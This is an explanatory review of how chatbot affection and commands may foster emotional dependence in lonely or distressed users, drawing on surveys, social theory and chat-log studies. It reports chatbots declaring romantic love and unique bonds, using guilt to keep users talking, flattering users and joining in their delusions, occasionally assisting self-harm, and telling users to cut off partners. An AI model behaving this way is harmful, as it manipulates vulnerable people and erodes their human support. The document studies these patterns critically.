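# Emotional attachment and commands in chatbot replies to vulnerable users: dependence and the effect on other sources of support

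## Affection and commands in chatbot replies: definitions and scale of use

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. People use chatbots mostly to find information and get work done, but a sizeable minority also use them for comfort, company or advice about their lives. Some replies are affectionate, some contain instructions, and some contain both, with a declaration of love or need followed by an instruction. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether this mix makes lonely or distressed people emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and whether it weakens the support they could get from family, friends and professionals or leads them back to that support.

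Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early conversational program, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It worked from scripted patterns, and Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that its limits were easy to detect. Replika, an app that appeared in 2017, offered users an artificial friend with whom they could keep up a relationship over months or years. Large language models, which learn to produce fluent text from large collections of writing, have since given a similar conversational range to chatbots not designed as friends.

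Companies build *companion chatbots*, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or role-play, and *general-purpose chatbots*, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks. This distinction describes what companies sell and is a poor guide to how people use it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) traces companionship to features that chatbots share however they are marketed, such as constant availability and personal responses. Some people form a relationship with a chatbot by accident while using it for work. *Relationship-seeking AI* is a model that developers or researchers have adjusted to show personality, feeling and personal interest in order to build a bond. Both companion and general-purpose chatbots could run on such a model.

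### One message and four replies

Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city writes to a chatbot late on a Sunday: "I've been on my own all weekend and nobody has called. I don't know what to do with myself." Here are four invented replies.

| Reply | Affection | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "A weekend alone can feel very long, and the first months in a new place are often hard." | No | No |
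| "I missed you this weekend. I love our talks, and you mean so much to me." | Yes | No |
| "Call your sister tonight." | No | Yes |
| "I missed you this weekend, and I love our talks. Call your sister tonight." | Yes | Yes |

An *expression of attachment* is a chatbot's statement that it loves, needs, misses or has a special bond with the user, such as "I missed you". The definition applies whether or not the system feels anything. Sympathy alone does not count, so the neutral reply is not an expression of attachment, because it acknowledges the man's loneliness without claiming that the chatbot has feelings of its own. A *directive* is a statement in which the chatbot tells the user to do or not do something, such as "Call your sister tonight". Softer suggestions, such as "you could ring your sister", also count.

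*Relational framing* is broader than either. It presents the exchange as a relationship rather than the use of a tool. For example, "We've got through worse weekends than this" does this without expressing love. A study that varies relational framing may therefore also vary expressions of attachment, or may leave them out.

The table omits what the command tells the user to do, although much of the dispute depends on it. The same affectionate opening could lead to "Call your sister tonight", which sends the man towards another person, or "Stay with me tonight", which keeps him talking to the chatbot. It could also lead to a command to do something else, such as "Put the phone away and go to sleep", or an instruction to take his medicine or resign from his job. If affection makes people more likely to do what they are told, it should make him more likely to call his sister in the first case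 and to stay up with the chatbot in the second. People who believe affection has this effect can therefore welcome or fear its combination with commands, depending on which command they have in mind.

Real replies can be harder to classify. "Call your sister, then come back and tell me everything" directs the man both to his sister and back to the chatbot. "Don't tell your sister, she wouldn't understand you as I do" doesn't tell him to do anything with the chatbot, but it leaves the chatbot as his only confidant, so it counts as a directive towards the chatbot. Directives to do something else need judging on their content, since advice to stop taking prescribed tablets could do serious harm without affecting anyone's social life.

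OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes, as an example of good practice, a reply to a user who prefers chatbots to people. The reply says it is glad the user enjoys the conversations and encourages connection with others, but it ends with a question that invites the user to keep talking.

A command to contact other people can strengthen a user's other support and still deepen his dependence on the chatbot. The man might ring his sister every Sunday because the chatbot tells him to, and grow closer to her while becoming less and less able to decide such things for himself. Another user might see less of friends simply because the chatbot is good company, but have no craving for it and no trouble stopping. Whether the mix of affection and commands fosters dependence is therefore a separate question from whether it weakens other support, and each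 needs its own evidence.

### Emotional dependence and vulnerable users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, defines emotional dependence as a combination of intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative emotion (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Put simply, an emotionally dependent user relies on the chatbot for comfort in a way that has become compulsive, exclusive or hard to stop.

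Dependence is more than frequent use or fondness. A woman who talks to a chatbot every evening, enjoys it, and forgets about it when friends visit is a frequent user. If she would be sorry to lose it, she is fond of it or attached to it. She becomes dependent if she starts cancelling the visits, cannot calm down after a bad day any other way, or tries to cut back and fails.

Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction in different terms. They call turning to an AI for emotional support "emotional reliance" and hold that it is not a problem in itself. They use "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or destructive of the user's autonomy. To identify it, they look for recognisable behaviours in what users write, such as difficulty disengaging or habitually handing important judgements to the system. They avoid setting a threshold by intensity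 alone, because that would mean deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

That last behaviour, like the word "submission" in the definition by Bengio and colleagues, makes directives part of the concept of dependence. A user who cannot make an ordinary choice until the chatbot tells them what to do shows one sign of dependence, even if the conversations are short and contain no affection. Following a single piece of sensible advice is not such a sign.

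Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish how people rely on a chatbot from how that reliance affects them. They applied their scheme to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories. At least one behaviour relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm in 10.5%. Neither percentage describes companion users in general, because the donors were volunteers and transcripts show little of users' lives offline. The difference between the percentages is still a reason not to treat every sign of reliance as harm. In a trial with ChatGPT, MIT Media Lab researchers similarly measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes.

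A *vulnerable user* is a person whose age, isolation, distress or mental illness makes harm from a reply more likely. People move in and out of this group; a bereavement, for example, may make someone vulnerable for a time. Bengio and colleagues cite studies which suggest that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use of AI. If so, the people whom a bad reply could hurt most may also receive the most replies. The effects of chatbot use would also be harder to measure, because a heavy user in poor mental health may have been unwell before the first conversation.

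*Other support* means the family, friends, partners, professionals and services, such as a crisis line, that a user could turn to besides the chatbot. *Displacement* occurs when contact with a chatbot replaces contact with people, so it can only happen to users who had some contact with people before. One respondent quoted in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American users, described "a very isolated life due to my health conditions" and relied on AI to meet social needs. In such a case, the isolation may have come first. If a study finds that chatbot users see few people, researchers can't tell whether chatbot use caused the isolation or the isolation led to chatbot use unless they have a record of the users' earlier lives.

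### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from 4% of American adults to nearly three in four teenagers, mostly because pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, reports that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% use them for companionship. The figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 members of Pew's standing panel conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so about one in five users has sought emotional support from them. The share is also one in five among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots.

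Studies that leave out non-users find higher rates of use. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports research in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half did. This second figure is the most relevant to vulnerable users, and it is consistent with the suggested link between distress and use.

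Elon University's figure of 27% of adult internet users covers a much broader group, counting anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes. Amusement was by far the most common of the seven. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when they felt lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

For the Elon survey, which they directed, Rainie and Husser (2026) drew 1,000 qualifying respondents from online panels in May 2026. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. By the definitions above, this is fondness and perhaps attachment. People with few social ties were more likely to say they would miss the chatbot a lot (32%) than the most sociable respondents (19%). Asked whom they would rather talk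 to, 59% of the 1,000 respondents chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and most of the rest valued both about equally.

The wording of the question matters even more in surveys of teenagers. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. They surveyed 1,458 teenagers, recruited through their parents, in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, published by Common Sense Media in 2025, gives a much higher figure, but it counts teenagers who have used a type of product for any reason, even once out of curiosity. In the Common Sense Media survey, 80% of teenagers put real friendships first.

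*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the broadest evidence from outside the United States, a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In online questionnaires, 68% said they had asked AI for advice and 33% said they had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness had led these young people to AI or AI had made them lonelier, nor whether AI was adding to their human relationships or replacing them. Around 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

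All these surveys count people who seek support or company, which does not by itself show dependence. The best-known estimate of something closer to dependence comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated that roughly 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the user percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. Bengio and colleagues cite the 0.15% figure in their review, but they took it from OpenAI, so it is not a separate measurement.

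OpenAI used a written guide that separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated how often these patterns occur in real ChatGPT conversations. The company acknowledges that a system that finds a useful share of these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones, as in screening for a rare disease.

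In a hypothetical example, 1,000 in every million weekly users have this kind of attachment, and a detector catches 800 of them but wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000. It would flag 1,500 users per million, or exactly 0.15%. Nearly half of those flags would be false alarms, even though the detector wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand users without the attachment. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate and warned that the number could change materially as its methods improved. The true figure could also be higher, since the detector would miss dependent users who never write anything that reveals their attachment.

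The estimate covers one general-purpose chatbot and excludes companion products, where attachment is part of what customers pay for. It also describes users rather than replies, so it cannot show whether those users had received affection, directives or both. The Elon survey comes a little closer to measuring directives, because Rainie and Husser asked whether AI ever seemed to behave in certain ways. In that survey, 27% of respondents said it seemed to want to keep them talking, and 6% said it seemed to discourage them from talking with other people. These are impressions, and a friendly question at the end of every reply could make a chatbot seem to want to keep users talking as easily as an outright "stay with me" could.

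## Theories of why affection and commands might create dependence

A chatbot that discourages a lonely user from talking with other people could deprive that user of company and, according to a sociological theory from 1962, would also make the user more likely to obey its next instruction. Psychologists have proposed other ways affection and commands could create emotional dependence, while rival theories predict that a chatbot's support would help people reconnect with each other. Scholars developed nearly all of these ideas to explain human relationships, so applying them to chatbots is itself a hypothesis.

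### Power-dependence theory

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined one party's power over another as the amount of the other's resistance it could overcome. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). That dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Power may go unnoticed for years, because it shows only when A demands something B would rather not do. It can also spread to unrelated matters. Emerson's example is a person who depends on someone for love and respect and follows them into crimes he would normally resist. By the same logic, a user who relies on a chatbot for comfort might follow its advice about a job or a prescription.

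Suppose that two users, Mara and Tom, both value a chatbot's comfort at 60 points. Mara has four people to confide in, while Tom has only his sister. Each also has one way of coping alone, such as taking a long walk. Dependence is the value of the chatbot's comfort divided by the number of other sources of comfort, including the way of coping alone. Mara's dependence is therefore 60 ÷ 5 = 12, and Tom's is 60 ÷ 2 = 30. Each command has a resistance score, and users obey the command if their dependence is at least that high.

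The chatbot now tells each of them to stop confiding in a particular person, an instruction with a resistance of 25. Mara ignores it because her dependence is only 12, but Tom, at 30, obeys. His dependence then doubles to 60 because he has only the walk left. The next instruction, to quit work, has a resistance of 50. Tom complies, though he would have refused the day before. If Mara had dropped one friend, her dependence would have risen only to 15, and she would still have kept her job.

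| Human confidants | Dependence if the comfort is worth 60 | Dependence if affection doubles its worth to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 0 | 60 | 120 |

In this model, affection increases dependence by making the chatbot's comfort more valuable. If expressions of attachment double that value, Tom's dependence reaches 60 even while he still confides in his sister, and he would resign if the chatbot asked. Mara's reaches 24, just below the level at which she would drop a friend. A command to seek out other people has the opposite effect. If "Join the choir" brings Tom a second confidant, his dependence falls from 30 to 20, and he would refuse to cut off his sister.

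Emerson gave only the direction of these effects and left their exact form to experiment, so the formula here is one simple choice among many. In two group experiments he briefly reports, members conformed more the more they had invested in the group, and less the more other groups accepted them. Those results support both predicted directions, but the experiments studied human groups and involved no declarations of love. The theory also deals with one need at a time. A new friend makes Tom less dependent on the chatbot for company, but if he has stopped making decisions for himself, he may need it for those as much as before.

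A dependent person may not look coerced. Emerson describes a process he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes his values so that obeying hurts less, but the imbalance of power remains. After cutting off his sister, Tom might decide that she never understood him anyway. A researcher reading the transcript would then see Tom agreeing with his chatbot and might miss his dependence on it.

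In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party can restore the balance in four ways: by wanting less, by finding alternatives, by making the stronger party want more from them, or by cutting off the stronger party's alternatives. Only the first two are much use to Tom, because the chatbot needs nothing from him and its maker has many other customers. The chatbot hides this when it says "I need you", because the words suggest that Tom has power over it in return.

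Dependence in Emerson's sense is also milder than emotional dependence, since everyone depends to some degree on whoever supplies something they want. In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) connect the two by treating dependence on a chatbot as a continuum that becomes harmful when users struggle to stop despite being hurt, for instance by risky behaviour that the chatbot requested. They cite Replika users who valued its support more when they had no human to rely on. They call for research to establish how few alternatives is too few.

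### Attachment theory

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. Under stress, people seek out someone they see as reliable and protective. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers of an attachment bond. People want to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort (a *safe haven*), and draw from it the confidence to go out and do things on their own (a *secure base*).

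De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four features of attachment. Replika users in one study felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked theirs below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence is weakest for the secure base.

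The difference between a safe haven and a secure base matters for dependence. The man alone on Sunday might feel bad, write to the chatbot and feel better. If the relief gets him out of the house, the chatbot has served as a secure base. If he only learns to go to the chatbot for relief, he will write sooner the next time, and because it always answers, he has no reason to try anyone else. Unreliable comfort could be worse, because people may become anxious about a relationship and seek reassurance more intensely when an attachment figure responds inconsistently. De Freitas suggests that abrupt software updates could have this effect on users.

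A chatbot can also present itself as the one in need. Attachment theorists describe a separate caregiving system, which moves people to comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. When a companion chatbot acts hurt that a user is leaving, the user has to give up a source of comfort and also abandon something that appears to need them. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. "I missed you" can then work as an implied command to stay, which makes affection and commands harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

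Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, point out that chatbots make only superficial requests and have no tangible needs, so users miss the benefits of making sacrifices for a partner. This adds to the worry about caregiving, because a friend who needs a lift to hospital stops needing it on arrival, while a user can only help a chatbot that claims to be lonely by talking to it more.

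De Freitas predicts that guilt appeals will keep users chatting longer the more attached they already are. De Freitas also expects guilt and a sense of responsibility for the chatbot to explain part of any reduction in contact with people that chatbot use causes, even after researchers account for users' search for comfort. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active companion users to test a model in which loneliness leads to intimacy with the chatbot, and the strength of this effect depends on insecure attachment and age. They caution that a survey taken at one time supports only limited conclusions about cause.

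### The analogy with coercive control

In a 2007 book on abusive relationships, the sociologist Evan Stark used the term *coercive control* for a pattern of domination through rules, isolation and fear as well as violence. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) uses this theory to identify five things to look for: isolation, secrecy, surveillance, restriction of autonomy and dependency. The paper is about AI systems that help one person manipulate another, so applying the list to a chatbot and its own user goes beyond what the paper covers.

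In a controlling relationship, one partner uses affection as an excuse for rules. That partner declares a special bond, describes friends and relatives as threats to it, asks for secrecy, and then presents each new restriction as proof of love. A chatbot can say all of these things. If it has memory, it can also bring up what the user confided months earlier.

The analogy with coercive control fails on enforcement, because a chatbot cannot lock a door, take someone's wages or hit anyone. De Freitas quotes a companion app whose character role-played grabbing the user's wrist to stop them leaving, but the user could still close the app. Victims of coercive control may stay because leaving is dangerous, whereas a chatbot user who leaves risks only sadness or guilt. A chatbot also has no clear intent to dominate. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) describes such systems as unconditionally obedient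 to human will, which is nearly the opposite of a controlling partner.

Stark's theory therefore works better as a checklist for reading transcripts than as an explanation of why users obey. Power-dependence theory explains obedience without assuming intent or punishment. But Stark's theory also predicts that commands that isolate the user should come first and more intrusive ones later, with affection as the stated reason for each. A chatbot that merely agreed with its user would not produce this sequence.

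### Resistance to commands

People often refuse to do as they are told. The psychologist Jack Brehm named this *reactance* in the 1960s. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom try to restore it, sometimes by doing the forbidden thing. *The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) had already described "negative control", in which an attempt at influence has the opposite effect, as it does with contrary young children. "Stay with me tonight" might therefore make the man leave, and "Call your sister tonight" might put him off calling her.

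Closeness may lower this resistance, because an order from someone who seems to care looks less like an attempt at control. This is the main reason to expect affection and commands to have a stronger effect together than separately. But a user who suspects that the affection is a sales technique may resist more.

According to self-determination theory, people need autonomy (a sense of choice), competence (a sense of ability) and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). An affectionate command offers connection but reduces choice. On this theory, a man who calls his sister to avoid disappointing a chatbot would be less likely to keep calling once the reminders stop than if he had called because he wanted to. An affectionate suggestion should therefore produce more lasting change than an affectionate command.

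The same theory suggests that dependence could develop without any commands. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) describes meeting these needs as generally healthy, but warns of problems when a digital system becomes the dominant, easiest or most predictable way to meet them. A companion chatbot offers instant connection, safe confession and steady approval, and human company may come to seem like hard work by comparison. If this account is right, commands could make an emotionally dependent user's situation more dangerous even if they did not cause the dependence.

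### Revenue and training

Companies have reasons to build affectionate chatbots even if they don't intend to make users dependent. According to Smith and colleagues, Microsoft judges its companion chatbot XiaoIce by conversational turns per session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. De Freitas notes that companion apps typically earn money from engagement, which gives them an incentive to add features that make leaving harder. A company that keeps whichever version holds people longest may end up with a clingy chatbot without intending to.

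Training can push in a similar direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model to produce more of the kinds of replies people prefer. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, warns that this and related methods can amplify supportive language and deference, and can make models too agreeable. Immediate approval measures how a reply felt, but not later outcomes such as whether the user slept or called a relative. One trial lasting several weeks also found that how much people like a chatbot doesn't always match how much they want to keep using it.

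These pressures explain affection better than commands. Few people enjoy taking orders, so training on approval should make commands rarer and gentler, except where they match what the user already wants. For example, if a man has half decided to stop speaking to his sister, a chatbot might tell him that he deserves better than her. Revenue from engagement, by contrast, favours one kind of command, telling the user to stay in the conversation. If incentives are the main cause, transcripts should contain few unprompted orders to cut off relatives and many replies that agree with users who are already withdrawing.

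### Displacement or complement

The *displacement hypothesis* holds that contact with a chatbot replaces contact with people. *Human 2.0?* (2026), a narrative review, describes one version in which users come to see the chatbot as more attentive than real people, feel let down by the people they know, and lose the motivation to seek them out. Social media at least connects users with other people, which a companion chatbot does not. Emerson's theory suggests another, less obvious way a chatbot could weaken friends' influence. In his example, two children have only each other to play with until one of them meets a third. The child with the new playmate then needs the original one less and gradually comes to dominate their games. Someone who starts using a chatbot may likewise need old friends less and listen to them less, even if the chatbot never criticizes them.

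According to the *complement hypothesis*, a chatbot adds to human support or makes it easier to find. One argument for this draws on resource substitution theory, which Campos-Castillo and colleagues discuss alongside Emerson's theory. It holds that people benefit most from a resource when they have few substitutes for it, so chatbots may most help people with little human support. Campos-Castillo and colleagues cite adolescents in the remote Arctic who valued a chatbot "built like a friend", and a survey in which transgender and non-binary young people were more likely than other sexual and gender minority youth to have talked to a chatbot as a friend for several days or longer. Someone whose family has rejected them may have no realistic alternative to the chatbot. Campos-Castillo and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know whether people with little support gain more from chatbots.

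Comfort could also build confidence for human contact, as the idea of a secure base implies. In the Common Sense Media survey, 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions. A shy person can rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot without embarrassment. De Freitas cites a study in which people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. These were users' own reports, but they raise the possibility that relational framing, which critics most want to remove, is what makes the practice carry over to human contact. Combining warmth with instruction is not harmful in itself either, since crisis-line workers use both.

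Power-dependence theory also suggests that a chatbot could reduce dependence. If a woman's only confidant is a controlling husband, a chatbot gives her another source of comfort, which reduces his power over her. If the chatbot directs her to a refuge or an old friend, it reduces its own power over her as well. Campos-Castillo and colleagues propose applying this principle by designing chatbots to teach social skills and refer users to local groups.

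*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) leaves open whether the relief people get from a chatbot helps them cope more broadly or narrows their options to a single relationship. The strength of the attachment is not enough to tell which is happening. Lakhan describes studies of a new attachment scale, with 1,259 participants, in which loneliness was associated with using AI in place of human contact but not with overall attachment. Attachment to a chatbot and withdrawal from people may therefore be separate, although it is unclear from this finding whether loneliness or substitution came first.

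### Doubts about attachment and addiction

Some psychologists doubt that the evidence justifies the terms "attachment" and "addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They accept that the connections can be meaningful to people and that involvement varies widely. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) had earlier questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction".

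Much of the research on problem use nonetheless uses criteria borrowed from addiction. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a study that compared online posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some posters could not stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one described chest pain when not chatting. These posts show that some people are suffering, but people who write about their chatbot habit online are unlikely to be typical users.

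The review weakens De Freitas's claim that users already show every marker of attachment. It weakens power-dependence theory less, because that theory requires only that a user wants something and has few other places to get it. Emotional dependence, as defined earlier, does not require a diagnosis of addiction either. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) similarly reserves the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm.

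### Where the predictions differ

The theories seem to conflict most directly over isolated users. Power-dependence theory predicts that these users will become the most dependent on a chatbot, and resource substitution theory predicts that they will benefit the most. Both could be right, because a user could feel much less lonely and also be unable to stop using the chatbot. Studies could therefore report a benefit or a harm depending on whether they measured only loneliness or only trouble stopping. The real disagreement is over whether the chatbot displaces human support or complements it. Users' contact with other people months later should fall if it displaces that support, and hold steady or rise if it complements it.

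To find out whether commands matter, researchers would need to vary affection and commands separately, and vary whether the commands direct users toward the chatbot or toward other people. If dependence grew just as fast with affection alone, that would favour the accounts based on comfort and unmet needs, and suggest that commands matter little. If "Stay with me" and "Call your sister" had opposite effects on dependence when paired with the same affection, that would favour power-dependence theory. Reactance theory would gain support if blunt commands backfired and adding affection prevented this.

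Two other explanations are that users depend on a chatbot because they lack other sources of comfort, or because they are attached to one particular companion. Lakhan suggests comparing a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant of equal ability, which would help distinguish between them. Users who lack other sources of comfort should do nearly as well with an equally comforting replacement, while users attached to a particular companion should continue to miss it.

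## What chatbots say to users in recorded conversations

In recorded conversations, chatbots declare love for users and tell them whom to leave and what to write, occasionally in the same reply. Researchers can use these records to test some predictions from theory, for example that commercial incentives would produce few unprompted orders to cut off relatives. The records provide less evidence about whether chatbots displace other sources of support, because a transcript includes only what the user mentioned about life away from the chatbot.

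### Declarations of love to users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who believed, or whose families believed, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. In nine of these logs, the user had developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

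The researchers wrote 28 codes, which are labels for things a message might contain, such as a chatbot's romantic interest in the user. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers checked 560 of the model's decisions, and 78% matched the majority view of three human readers.

The model's accuracy varied widely between codes. Human readers agreed with 19 of 20 of the model's decisions about whether a chatbot had expressed romantic interest. But they accepted only one of the six messages the model had flagged as expressing friendship, so the counts for that code are unreliable.

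On average, a chatbot expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of its messages to a user, and 14 of the 19 users received at least five such messages. Chatbots also claimed a unique connection with the user in 7.7% of messages. Messages counted as such claims only if they explicitly compared the chatbot with other people, as when one chatbot promised to keep telling a user the truth "even if no one else listens". Seventeen users received at least five of these claims, which praise the chatbot at the expense of the user's other support. Sixteen users said at least five times that they felt alone or misunderstood, but the counts do not show whether their loneliness came before or after the chatbot's claims.

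Moore and colleagues report both 19 and 15 as the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. Fifteen matches their frequency table, which counts users with at least five such messages, while 19 probably includes anyone with at least one. The lower figure is safer because a single flag in a log of thousands of messages could easily be a mistake. Human readers rejected three of the 12 user messages that the model had flagged as romantic.

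Moore and colleagues write that the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the three messages after a user did so, but 7.4 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change in probability. Romantic messages from chatbots make up about 11.5% of all messages in the logs, a higher share than the average per user because the longer logs contained more romance. By the researchers' formula, the chance of at least one among any three messages is 1 − (1 − 0.115)³, or about 31%. That is equivalent to odds of 0.45 (0.31 ÷ 0.69). Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives 3.3, which is a probability of about 77%. On these figures, the chatbot was about two and a half times as likely as usual to express romantic interest after the user had done so.

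Even this increase need not be a response to what the user had just written. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally long conversations, ten are love stories. Users and the chatbot declare love only in those ten, where the chatbot does so in 60% of all three-message stretches, whatever the user has just said. The chatbot's overall rate is 6%, but its rate after a user's declaration is 60%, ten times higher, even though the users' declarations had no effect.

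The calculation also starts from the user's message, so it cannot show who expressed love first. Chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages in these logs, and users sent 24,678. In one log, a user writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a character from it, and fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters in that role.

### Romance and the length of conversations

Emotional dependence should make it hard to stop talking, so Moore and colleagues examined how long conversations continued after each kind of message. For each code they fitted this equation to individual messages:

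log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message carries the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising *e* to the power of β₁ gives the ratio of messages remaining after a coded message to those remaining after an uncoded one at the same relative point in a conversation. For romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the ratio was more than two. A romantic message halfway through a conversation was therefore followed, on average, by more than twice as many messages as an unromantic one at the same point.

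The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but it does not establish that romance kept people talking. The problem is that it controls for a message's position as a fraction of the conversation, and at any given fraction, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. Suppose one conversation has 1,000 messages, with a declaration of love at message 500, and another has 400 messages and no romance. At the halfway points, 500 messages remain in the romantic conversation and 200 in the other, so love appears to predict two and a half times as much further talk. But the first half of the romantic conversation, before anyone mentioned love, was already two and a half times as long as the first half of the other.

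Moore and colleagues conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", but their regression does not establish that romantic talk lengthens conversations. They acknowledge in their summary that romantic talk could either promote heavy use or result from it. A lonely person looking for a partner might also be more likely both to talk romantically and to chat for hours. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because messages from the same person resemble each other, but this adjustment does not remove differences between people. One user supplied 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total.

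The study has no comparison group of unharmed users, so it cannot show whether chatbots declare love more often to people who come to harm. Where the logs recorded the model, 81% of messages involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. Another 11.8% involved GPT-5, which still flattered users and joined in their delusions, although there was too little data to compare the two models.

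### Commands in conversations with Claude

None of the 28 codes covers commands in general. The closest ones record whether a chatbot encouraged or discouraged self-harm and violence. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. The 9.9% figure may be too high, because human readers checked ten messages that the model had flagged as assisting self-harm and confirmed only three.

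*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring directives. The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for *situational disempowerment*, which occurs when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For actions, they rated the potential as high when a user handed over personal decisions, such as what to say to a partner.

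One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings checked were within one step of a human's rating. The researchers then used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to group similar conversations and describe each group without showing anyone the originals.

Fewer than one conversation in 100 (13,172 in all) had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's actions. In these, Claude most often wrote complete scripts for the user to send. It also made decisions and drew up plans. Direct commands were less common. Some scripts for romantic messages came with orders about timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. In a separate group of conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "abusive" and issued instructions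 such as "you must leave" and "block them". These quotations come from the tool's summaries, which paraphrase, so they may not be Claude's exact words.

Users usually asked for the instructions, with questions such as "what should I do?". This fits the prediction that incentives would lead chatbots to agree with people who are already withdrawing more often than to order anyone to withdraw. Instructions can still do harm when users ask for them. If a woman tells Claude about one bad evening and asks whether to leave her husband, "you must leave" may lead her to give up an important source of support, though it may be good advice if he has been violent. Claude and a researcher reading the transcript both have only her account.

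In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Training chatbots on user approval could therefore reward them for telling users what to do when users ask.

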